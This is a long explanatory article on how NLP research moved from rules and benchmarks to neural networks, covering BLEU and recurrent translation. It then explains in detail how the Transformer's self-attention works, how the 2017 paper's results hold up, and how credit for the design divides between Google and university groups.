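# How the Transformer, a company invention, changed academic research on language

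## What was language research like before 2017?

The Transformer is a neural network design that a team at Google published in 2017 in a paper about machine translation. Within a few years almost every language system used it, and university researchers had rearranged much of their work around it. Their field, natural language processing (NLP), is the building and study of computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs, speech recognisers and software that finds the subject and verb of a sentence.

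Natural language processing (NLP) began with machine translation in the late 1940s. Its professional society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), had "machine translation" in its name until 1968. The ACL runs the field's main conferences and journals (the ACL venues), and conference papers in NLP count as full publications. The ACL Anthology, a free online archive, holds the papers, which makes them unusually easy to count.

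### Predicting the next word

A language model learns to predict missing or next words. Given "the cat sat on the", it returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The oldest way to estimate these probabilities is to count. Suppose a collection of text contains "sat on the" 400 times, and "mat" comes next 60 times. The model gives "mat" a probability of 60/400, or 0.15. Multiplying such probabilities word by word gives a probability for a whole sentence. Translation and speech recognition systems used these sentence probabilities to choose among candidate outputs, because the likeliest sentence is usually the most fluent.

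Most sequences of six or seven words never occur in any collection of text, so a model that predicts the next word by counting sequences can look back only a few words. Its counts for "mat" also don't help it predict "rug", although the words have similar meanings.

A neural network replaces the table of counts with arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curved function to each sum, and repeats this through several layers. Training starts from random weights. A program repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to make that answer more probable. For next-word prediction, the last layer produces one score per word, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.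 Scores of 3 for "mat", 2 for "rug" and 0 for "moon" give 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which become probabilities of about 71, 26 and 3.5 per cent.

Words must also enter this arithmetic as numbers, so each word is represented by a word vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the network, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. What the network learns about "mat" therefore roughly carries over to "rug".

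### From rules to test sets

In the first decades of NLP, most researchers wrote rules by hand. A linguist would spell out that French usually puts the adjective after the noun, and a programmer would turn thousands of such statements into software. "The age of rules" is a crude label for this period, but it is good enough for a contrast with what came next. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Natural Language Processing*, found four separate phases between the late 1940s and the early 1990s.

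Funding pressure forced part of the change. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, saw no prospect of useful machine translation any time soon, and American funding shrank. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, with restarting it in the mid-1980s by centring the programme on evaluation. Kenneth Church recalls in Church and Hestness (2019), *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, that before then evaluation "was not a thing". The sequence of events is less open to doubt than Church's opinion that no other sort of programme could have won funding, because he was a participant and an admirer.

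Researchers came to evaluate systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed test sets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a benchmark into four parts: a task, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric, and a public ranking. It credits DARPA with the authority and money to make this format the norm.

The Penn Treebank is the dataset that NLP researchers remember best. From 1989 to 1992, a group at the University of Pennsylvania collected over 4.5 million words of American English and labelled each word with its part of speech. Marcus (1993) explains in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* that a program assigned the first labels and people corrected them, at more than 3,000 words an hour after a month's practice. The group also marked the rough grammatical structure of each sentence in over half the text. Although this was a university project,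 the early tagging program, written by Church, came from AT&T Bell Labs, the seed money from General Electric, and the main grants from DARPA, the Air Force and the Army. Marcus told the Air Force in 1993 that about half the papers at that summer's ACL workshop on large text collections used the material.

Programs could use counts from labeled text to estimate what linguists used to write down as rules, and statistical methods displaced those rules during the 1990s. In translation, this meant phrase-based systems, which grew out of work at IBM and learned from millions of paired sentences how often one phrase translated another. The University of Edinburgh's free Moses toolkit made such a system available to anyone.

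Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers about these years. The older ones remembered a small community where everybody knew each other and a surprising demonstration was proof enough. After the Treebank came out, one said, "the climb started". Another traced the pressure for yearly scores to Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001. The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the turn to scores was good. Some blamed it for holding back ideas that did not score well at once, including neural networks. Others thought shared scores had brought people together and eliminated elegant methods that did not work. All but one of the interviewees worked in the United States, and all had stayed in the field, so the sample leaves out anyone the change drove away.

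The field's size was probably also a cause, since researchers can judge each other's work by reputation in a field of a few hundred people but not in one of many thousands. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 different authors in ACL venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, a 25-fold rise. Their index misses some workshops and recent papers, so the 2022 figure is, if anything, too low. The number of first-time authors began to grow exponentially in the mid-2010s, when neural networks were taking over the field and before the Transformer could have started the growth.

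### Scoring a translation

Translation is hard to score because a sentence has many right translations. Human judges can do it, but they may need weeks or months. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a cheaper metric that measures how many words and short phrases a machine's output shares with one or more professional translations, called references. All four authors worked at IBM, and DARPA paid for part of the research.

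The simplest measure of overlap is the share of output words that occur in a reference, but a useless output can get a perfect score. The output "the the the the the the the" scores 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, which lowers the score here to 2/7. It also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, which rewards correct word order. Papineni and colleagues compared two English versions of a Chinese sentence, one beginning "It is a guide to action" and the other "It is to insure the troops forever hearing". The first scored 17/18 on single words and 10/17 on pairs, while the second scored 8/14 and 1/13.

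BLEU combines the four counts in a geometric mean and adds a penalty for short output:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of matching runs of $n$ words. The brevity penalty BP equals 1 when the output is longer than the references and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ is the output length. A translation half as long as the references loses about 63 per cent of its score. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply it by 100, and even human translations score far below the maximum. In the original tests, a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. The three commercial systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09 against two references.

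Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten Chinese speakers who lived in the United States. But each correlation came from only five points, for three machine systems and two human translators, with a wide gap between the machines and the people. A line through such points will nearly always fit well. BLEU did rank two close machine systems in the same order as the judges. Fourteen years later Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a system directly to raise its BLEU score, and the score went up but the human ratings did not. A difference of a point or so between two good systems is weak evidence that one is better, yet papers regularly relied on differences that small.

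### Neural networks take over

Around 2013 neural methods began to displace the statistical ones. A group at Google released word2vec, which produces word vectors by training a small network to predict a word's neighbours. A year later Stanford University researchers published GloVe, which fits the vectors to a table of how often words occur near each other. Both were free to download and became widely used. Gururaja and colleagues found that 21 per cent of all papers in the Anthology for 2019 cited GloVe.

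Translation followed in 2014, again from both sides. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, worked at Google. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, worked mainly at the Université de Montréal, and their paper came out the same month. Both used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory is a list of numbers, the state. At each step the network computes a new state from the old state and the vector of the next word:

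$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A translation system needs two of these networks. To turn "the cat sleeps" into French, the first network, the encoder, reads "the", then "cat", then "sleeps", updating its state after each word without producing any output. Its final state is a single vector that must represent the entire sentence. The second network, the decoder, starts from that vector and computes a probability for every French word. If "le" is the most likely, it becomes the next input, and the decoder computes probabilities for the second word. This continues until the most likely next item is an end-of-sentence marker. In practice, the program keeps several partial translations and picks the best complete one. During training, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes, the decoder receives the correct translation, and the error signal runs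 back through both networks so that they learn together.

Sutskever and colleagues reached a BLEU score of 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, narrowly beating a phrase-based system's 33.3. This was the first time a purely neural translator had beaten a phrase-based one on a large test. The score came from combining five networks; a single network scored 30.6. The best system in that year's competition scored 37.0 with the same scoring script and 35.8 on the competition's own site, a difference almost as large as the neural system's lead over the phrase-based one.

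### One word at a time

The Montreal results were much worse. The recurrent translator scored 13.9 on the full test, where Moses scored 33.3. The gap was smaller on sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unfamiliar vocabulary, where the scores were 27.0 and 35.4. On long sentences the output could lose the original meaning entirely. The system translated one sentence about licensed marijuana and a ban on cannabis businesses near schools into French about children's rights and a blood-collection company. Cho and colleagues suspected that a single vector of fixed length could not hold all the information in a long sentence. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) put the limit at around 20 words and proposed splitting long sentences into clauses.

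Sutskever and colleagues at Google did not have this problem. Their vector had 8,000 numbers and the Montreal one 1,000, and the Montreal group had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. The Google team also found that feeding in the source sentence backwards raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because this put the first source words close to the first words of the translation. So part of the problem was size and training. The more lasting remedy was attention, which *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) introduced to translation. Attention lets the decoder use all the encoder's states instead of only the last.

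Attention did not make recurrent networks faster. The network's state after each word depends on its state after the previous word, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in a row, however many processors are available. The usual hardware, the graphics processing unit (GPU), is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, but a recurrent network can use that ability only within a step or by processing many sentences at the same time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the Transformer paper, that memory limits how many long sentences can be processed together.

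Engineers worked around this by using more GPUs, but training was still slow. Sutskever and colleagues spread their network over eight GPUs and got 3.7 times the speed of one, yet training took about ten days. Wu and colleagues needed about six days on 96 GPUs for English to French, and they had to design parts of their network around the hardware. An encoder that reads in both directions captures context better, but each such layer has to finish before the next can start, so they used only one, at the bottom. They complained that slow training slowed experiments, even though they had access to Google's machines.

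*Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) gives an idea of how much computing careful work on recurrent translators required. To find out which design choices mattered, the team made several hundred training runs on one English-to-German task, using more than 250,000 GPU hours, or about 28 years on a single chip. Few university groups could have paid for that study, which came from Google, as the Transformer did three months later.

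## How does self-attention work, and what did the 2017 paper show?

Before 2017, attention was mostly an addition to recurrent networks, linking the decoder to the source sentence. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence, kept the attention, and also applied it within each sentence, which is called self-attention. The network updates each word's vector with a weighted average over the words of the same text, computing the weights from the words themselves.

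*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the design, uses the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word vector for "bank" starts out the same whether the word means a financial institution or a riverbank. A recurrent network reading left to right has to keep "bank" in its memory until it reaches "river" four words later. In a single step, self-attention compares "bank" with all the other words, and if "river" gets a high weight, the new vector for "bank" moves towards the riverside meaning.

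### Queries, keys and values

For each word, the network computes three shorter vectors by multiplying the word's vector by three tables of weights, which it learns in training. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain these vectors as three roles that a word plays. The query represents the word while the network is updating it. The key represents the word when the network compares it with another word's query. The value is what the word contributes to the average.

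To update a word, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A larger dot product means a closer match. The network divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The new vector is the average of all the values with those weights. Written for all words together, with one row per word in the tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

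$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V$$

In this example, self-attention updates the vector for "banks" in the sentence "River banks flood". The vectors are invented and have two numbers each. The query for "banks" is (1, 0).

| Word | Key | Value | Dot product with query | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
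| banks | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| flood | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The softmax raises *e* to each scaled score, which gives 2.03, 1 and 2.03, then divides each result by their total, 5.06, to get weights of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The first entry of the output is 0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 5, or about 6.0. The second is 0.40 × 0 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 5, or about 4.0. The new vector for "banks" is therefore roughly (6.0, 4.0), and four fifths of the weight goes to the two neighbouring words that show which kind of bank is meant.

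### Why divide by √d_k?

Dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance $d_k$. The Transformer used keys of 64 numbers, so a typical score would be around 8 in size. If two words score 8 and 0, the softmax gives them 99.97 and 0.03 per cent of the weight, and a small change in either score barely changes those weights. Training works by measuring how small changes affect the output, so it gets hardly any signal from such scores. Dividing by 8 reduces the scores to 1 and 0, which gives weights of 73 and 27 per cent and makes the softmax about 600 times more sensitive to a small change in its input.

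Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was the reason scaling helped. They were trying to explain why an older kind of attention, which computes each score with a small neural network, seemed to beat unscaled dot products when the vectors were long. For this they cited Britz and colleagues, whose results support the claim less strongly than the citation implies. The older kind came out slightly ahead, but changing the vector length from 128 to 1,024 had little effect. Textbooks and surveys such as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) now present the explanation as settled. The arithmetic behind it is sound. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products for their speed, because hardware makers have spent decades optimising matrix multiplication.

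### Several heads

A single set of weights gives a single average, which mixes information that a word may need to keep separate. "Banks", for example, may need its topic from one word and its grammatical role from another. The Transformer therefore runs eight attention computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own query, key and value tables. Every word's vector has 512 numbers, but each head works with vectors of 64, so the eight heads together take about as much computation as one full-size head. The network joins the eight outputs end to end into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another table of learned weights.

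Training alone determines what each head does. Vaswani and colleagues published pictures of heads that seemed to follow grammar, including several that linked "making" to the distant words "more difficult". Uszkoreit gave a pair of sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other, so French needs a different pronoun in each. The Transformer translated both correctly, which Google Translate at the time did not, and one head's weights shifted between the two nouns accordingly. These examples were hand-picked, and Vaswani and colleagues claimed only that attention could make models easier to interpret.

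### Word order and hidden words

Self-attention by itself ignores word order. In "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the query for "dog" meets the same three keys and the same three values, so "dog" would end up with the same vector in both. The network fixes this by adding a position encoding, a vector that depends only on a word's place in the text, to each word vector at the start:

$$PE_{(pos,2i)}=\sin\big(pos/10000^{2i/512}\big),\qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)}=\cos\big(pos/10000^{2i/512}\big)$$

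Each pair of numbers behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest pair is (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2, and it completes a turn about every six words. The slowest takes about 60,000. Moving a fixed number of places along the text always turns a given hand by the same angle, and Vaswani and colleagues guessed that this would make relative distance easy to learn. Position vectors learned in training worked almost equally well, but Vaswani and colleagues chose the sines and cosines because they hoped the network would then handle texts longer than any in its training data. They did not test this.

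The decoder must predict each word of the translation from the earlier ones, but in training it receives the whole correct translation and could copy the next word from it. A mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later words to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If a decoder were producing "River banks flood", "flood" would be hidden while it processed "banks". The remaining scores, 0.71 and 0, would give weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and an output of (6.7, 3.3).

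### The rest of the network

After each attention step comes a feed-forward layer, a small network that treats every word separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward layer expands a word's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. Information passes between words only in the attention steps, and the feed-forward layers then process the information gathered for each word. The paper's title, *Attention Is All You Need*, understates their role, since they have about 2.1 million weights in an encoder layer and attention has about 1.05 million.

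Two further devices keep a deep stack of layers trainable. A residual connection adds the input of each step to its output, so the step only has to learn a correction. Layer normalisation rescales each word's vector to a standard mean and spread. The 2017 paper normalised after each step, but Jurafsky and Martin note that most current models normalise before it because that works better.

The encoder is a stack of six such layers. The decoder also has six, each with an extra attention step in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. This is the older use of attention, and it lets the decoder use the source sentence as it translates. After the last decoder layer, a softmax gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words, and the English-German system had about 37,000 of them.

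### What it costs, and why it suits graphics processors

Vaswani and colleagues compared their layer with a recurrent one by counting operations. Suppose a text has $n$ = 50 words, each represented by a vector of $d$ = 512 numbers. Self-attention compares each word with every word, and each comparison multiplies 512 pairs of numbers, so the count grows as $n^2d$, here 1.28 million. A recurrent layer multiplies its state by a 512 × 512 table once per word, so the count grows as $nd^2$, here 13.1 million. Self-attention therefore needs about a tenth as many multiplications in this example, but it needs more than a recurrent layer when the text has more words than each vector has numbers.

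The comparison slightly favors the Transformer because it covers only the comparing and averaging. The feed-forward layer alone adds 105 million multiplications for the same 50 words, and the query, key and value tables add more. *The Best of Both Worlds*, a follow-up study at Google by Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), provides a better comparison. It reports 31.2 billion operations for one pass through a large Transformer with 50 tokens on each side, and 28.1 billion for a recurrent translator with almost the same number of weights. Although the Transformer did slightly more arithmetic, each GPU processed 50 training examples a second with it, compared with only 30 with the recurrent system.

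A recurrent layer must process a 50-word sentence one word at a time, but in self-attention no word's update depends on another word's update in the same layer. Multiplying the 50-row query table by the 50-column key table produces all 2,500 scores, and a GPU can work on them all at the same time. The layers still have to run in order, but each stack has six however long the sentence is. In the decoder, the mask stops each position from drawing on later words, so training can cover all 50 next-word predictions in one pass. When the trained system translates, however, it still has to write one word at a time, which Vaswani and colleagues listed among the problems left to solve.

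"Attention Is All You Need" also gave a reason to expect better translations. In a recurrent network, information from the first word must be preserved through 49 updates to reach the fiftieth, whereas self-attention connects the two words directly. These shorter paths should make relations between distant words easier to learn. NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews, and one reviewer wanted this tested on long sentences.

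In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested whether shorter paths between words help a system handle agreement over long distances. They gave each system a correct German translation and a copy in which the verb did not agree with its subject, and recorded how often it assigned the correct one a higher probability. When subject and verb were more than ten words apart, the Transformer chose correctly 97.1 per cent of the time and the best recurrent system 96.3 per cent. From 13 words on, the recurrent system was as good or better. A convolutional network, which builds each word's vector from a window of neighbours and also has shorter paths than a recurrent one, chose correctly only 84.9 per cent of the time. The Transformer was clearly better on ambiguous words, such as the German *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a queue. Shorter paths were therefore a plausible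 explanation, but probably not the main reason the translations improved.

### The translation results

The main experiments used standard data from the 2014 round of WMT, an annual translation competition: 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. On one machine with eight GPUs, the base model, with 65 million weights, trained for 12 hours, and a larger one, with 213 million, trained for 3.5 days. The table gives BLEU scores and the compute used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). An ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

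| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| Deep-Att | – | 39.2 | – | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep-Att ensemble | – | 40.4 | – | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
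| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.0 or 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

GNMT here is the version of Wu and colleagues' recurrent Google system that they tuned directly for BLEU. Deep-Att and MoE are also recurrent, and ByteNet and ConvS2S are convolutional.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. For the base model, 12 hours × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations a second gives 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. This method measures the hardware time a system used, which is the right measure for anyone paying for it, but does not count the operations the model needed.

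The Transformer's strong result was in English-to-German translation. The base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the compute of the earlier system that used the least. The big model scored another BLEU point higher, but it used as much compute as a single GNMT network and more than twice as much as a single ConvS2S. The abstract's claim of "a small fraction of the training costs" holds for the big model only in French, where it used about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single system. The base model scored lower in French than every other system in the table.

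The big model's French score differs between two versions of the paper. In the conference version, Vaswani and colleagues reported 41.0, which beats all earlier single networks but not the two best ensembles. The abstract and results table of a later version have 41.8, which would beat those ensembles too, but its running text still has 41.0. In the conclusion of both versions, they claim to beat ensembles only for German, which fits the lower figure.

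Small gaps in BLEU scores can come from how the text is prepared for scoring. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's output with several common ways of splitting and cleaning the text. The scores differed by as much as 1.8 points for German to English, and by 0.8 for English to German. Post could not tell from the Transformer paper, or from several other famous papers, exactly which set-up each had used. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 papers and found that recent ones often copied earlier scores without checking that they were comparable. Scoring differences probably can't explain the Transformer's German lead of two points over the best ensemble, but they could explain its French lead of 0.4 points over the best single network, using the figure in the conference version.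 The Transformer paper reported no human ratings or tests of statistical significance.

Chen and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by retraining the Transformer and ConvS2S in one framework and scoring them the same way. The big Transformer reached a BLEU score of 27.94 in German, against 25.01 for ConvS2S, and 40.73 in French, against 39.49. The Transformer still led, although its scores were lower than in 2017, partly because the team skipped some processing that raises BLEU.

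### How much of the gain came from the design?

Vaswani and colleagues also changed the base model one part at a time and measured the effect on a separate English-to-German set. A selection of their results:

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
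| Eight layers | 25.5 |
| Word vectors of 256 numbers instead of 512 | 24.5 |
| Word vectors of 1,024 numbers | 26.0 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| The big model | 26.4 |

Most of these differences are under a point, and one of the NIPS reviewers asked for significance tests here as well. The size of the model mattered most. Dropout sets a random tenth of the numbers at certain points in the network to zero during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Removing it lowered the score more than cutting the attention heads from eight to one. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the right word. Both techniques also work in other kinds of network, so part of the Transformer's score came from good training methods rather than self-attention.

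Chen and colleagues tested this directly. They gave a recurrent translator several of the Transformer's techniques, including layer normalisation, label smoothing and attention with several heads, and it beat the big Transformer by 28.49 to 27.94 in German and 41.00 to 40.73 in French. It took about as long to train, but on 32 GPUs rather than 16. In 2018, then, a recurrent network with some of the Transformer's parts could match its quality but not its training efficiency. Mixtures of the two designs did better still. With a recurrent decoder, a Transformer encoder scored 41.12 in French, and an encoder with Transformer layers stacked on recurrent ones scored 41.67.

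The training method was also hard to reproduce from the paper alone. One NIPS reviewer who rebuilt the system had to find many settings in the published code, and found that a simple method that works for recurrent networks seemed to fail. The Transformer needed a schedule in which the size of each weight adjustment grows for the first 4,000 steps and then shrinks. Harvard NLP's *The Annotated Transformer* (2018) walked readers through a working version in about 400 lines of code, because the design had a reputation for being hard to implement correctly.

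### Parsing, and what the paper left out

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on one other task, parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They treated it as translation, with the sentence as input and its tree, written as a string of brackets and labels, as output. They trained a four-layer Transformer on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, with hardly any adjustment for the task. It achieved an F1 score of 91.3, a measure that combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the system finds. An earlier recurrent network that also treated parsing as translation had scored 88.3, and the best specialised parser trained on the same sentences had scored 91.7.

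With about 17 million extra sentences, the Transformer scored 92.7 on a parsing test. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that only one earlier system had done better, though their own table lists two, at 93.0 and 93.3. The test appears only in the longer online version of the paper, not the conference version. The result is good evidence that the network was not specific to translation, since researchers had spent decades building parsers by hand for this benchmark.

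Vaswani and colleagues trained each network on examples of a single task, with no pre-training on general text. They did not report a general language model, although their decoder is close to one, since it predicts each next word from the source sentence and the words before it. They planned to work on images, audio, video, longer inputs and faster generation. Google's announcement went further and recommended the design for "language understanding" in general, on the evidence of two translation benchmarks and one parsing test.

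## How much of the Transformer came from industry?

Eight people designed the Transformer while they worked at Google, so it is fair to call the design a company invention. But they assembled it mostly from published parts, and university groups had developed several of the most important ones.

### Where the parts came from

Attention for translation came from the Université de Montréal. Kyunghyun Cho, then a postdoctoral researcher there, recalls in the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* that his supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, suggested he work on machine translation, in which he had no background. Later an intern, Dzmitry Bahdanau, came to him with the idea of attention. Their 2014 system still had a recurrent encoder and decoder. In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues at Stanford University scored the encoder's states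 with plain dot products, which is the Transformer's rule without the division by √d_k.

Attention within a single text appeared at the University of Edinburgh in 2016. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata built a recurrent network that, at each word, also took a weighted average over its memories of the earlier words. This helped the network retain information, but it still processed one word at a time, so attention did not make it faster.

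In the same year, Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Jakob Uszkoreit at Google dropped the recurrence (Google Research, *Jakob Uszkoreit*). Their system judges whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A woman is playing a violin" implies "Someone is making music". For each word in one sentence, it takes a weighted average over the words of the other, so the average for "violin" might come mostly from "music". A small feed-forward network compares each word with its average, and another uses the sum of these comparisons to make the judgment. The system doesn't need to process the words one after another. The basic version ignored word order, and an optional step that applied attention within each sentence made it slightly more accurate. Vaswani and colleagues cited this paper as the exception when they wrote that attention was nearly always used with a recurrent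 network.

In March 2017 Zhouhan Lin and colleagues, from IBM and Montreal, published a method for representing a sentence by many weighted averages over its words. The Transformer's heads do something similar, but Lin's group computed the averages from the states of a recurrent network. Two months later Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook released ConvS2S, a convolutional translation model that the Transformer outperformed in June. ConvS2S had no recurrence, marked word positions with learned vectors, and used attention to the source sentence in every decoder layer. The Transformer is similar, and its main change was to replace the windows of neighbouring words with attention over the whole text.

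The supporting parts also came from both companies and universities. Microsoft researchers introduced residual connections, a group at the University of Toronto developed dropout and layer normalisation, and label smoothing came from Google. Universities did much of the work on attention itself, but companies did most of the work on removing recurrence from translation. Vaswani and colleagues name three earlier systems designed to reduce step-by-step computation, one from Google, one from its sister company DeepMind and one from Facebook.

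### Was there a Transformer in 1991?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, dates the idea to his time at the Technical University of Munich. In March 1991 he published a report on what he called fast weight programmers. The weights of an ordinary network stay fixed once training ends. In Schmidhuber's design, one network changes the weights of another as it reads the input. Each change is the product of two vectors, which correspond to a key and a value.

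The link to self-attention is easiest to see without the softmax and the scaling. The new vector for a word is then the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. Rearranging the sum gives

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\,q=Wq$$

where $W$ is a single table of numbers. For the three words of "River banks flood", with the same keys and values as in the earlier example, the table is

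$$W=\begin{pmatrix}15&5\\5&15\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying it by the query (1, 0) gives (15, 5). Adding up the values directly gives the same result: 1 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 1 × (5, 5). A program can therefore update $W$ after each word and discard the separate keys and values. This is what a fast weight programmer does. The softmax rules out the shortcut, because the program can compute the weights only after it has compared the query with every key.

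Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved this equivalence for linearised self-attention, a later variant that replaces the softmax with something simpler. They also pointed out that a table of fixed size can store only a limited number of pairs. In the example, the keys for "River" and "banks" are at right angles, so the table can hold both without confusion. The key for "flood" overlaps with both, so after it is added, the query for "River" returns (15, 5) instead of the stored value (10, 0).

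Schmidhuber has complained, as Analytics India Magazine reported, that Vaswani did not mention this work, which he calls equivalent "apart from normalization". The Transformer paper does not cite it. Schmidhuber co-wrote two of the paper's 40 references, but both are about how recurrent networks handle long-distance relations. He repeated the claim in a long essay in June 2026, with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI, which was co-founded by Llion Jones, who co-wrote the Transformer paper.

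In reply, akmaier accepted in *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter piece written with AI assistance, that the core of linear attention was already present in the early 1990s, but credited the 2017 team with finding a combination that worked on real text: scaled dot products, several heads, position information, normalisation, a training recipe and a layout that suited the hardware. This division of credit seems right. The equivalence has been proved, but only for a simplified form of one component. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* (2026) classes fast weight programmers as recurrent networks, the type the Google team wanted to replace. There is also no sign that the team drew on the 1991 report, and the proof of equivalence came four years after their paper. Schmidhuber's claim therefore moves some credit for the idea from a company to a university, but it does not change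 the account of how the Transformer came about.

### The eight authors

"Attention Is All You Need" has a first-page note in which the authors say that they contributed equally and that their names are in random order, and describe what each person did. Google Brain was Google's deep learning research group.

| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Google Research | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and began testing the idea |
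| Ashish Vaswani | Google Brain | Designed and built the first Transformers with Polosukhin, and took part in every aspect |
| Illia Polosukhin | None; did the work at Google Research | Designed and built the first Transformers with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Google Brain | Proposed scaled dot products, several heads and the sine and cosine position vectors |
| Niki Parmar | Google Research | Built, tuned and tested "countless model variants" |
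| Llion Jones | Google Research | Wrote the first codebase, tried further variants, and worked on fast translation and the pictures of attention |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Google Brain | Built Tensor2Tensor, the software that replaced the first codebase, with Gomez |
| Aidan Gomez | University of Toronto; did the work at Google Brain | Built Tensor2Tensor with Kaiser |

A study that counts affiliations would record the Transformer paper as a collaboration between Google and the University of Toronto, which would overstate the university's part in the project.

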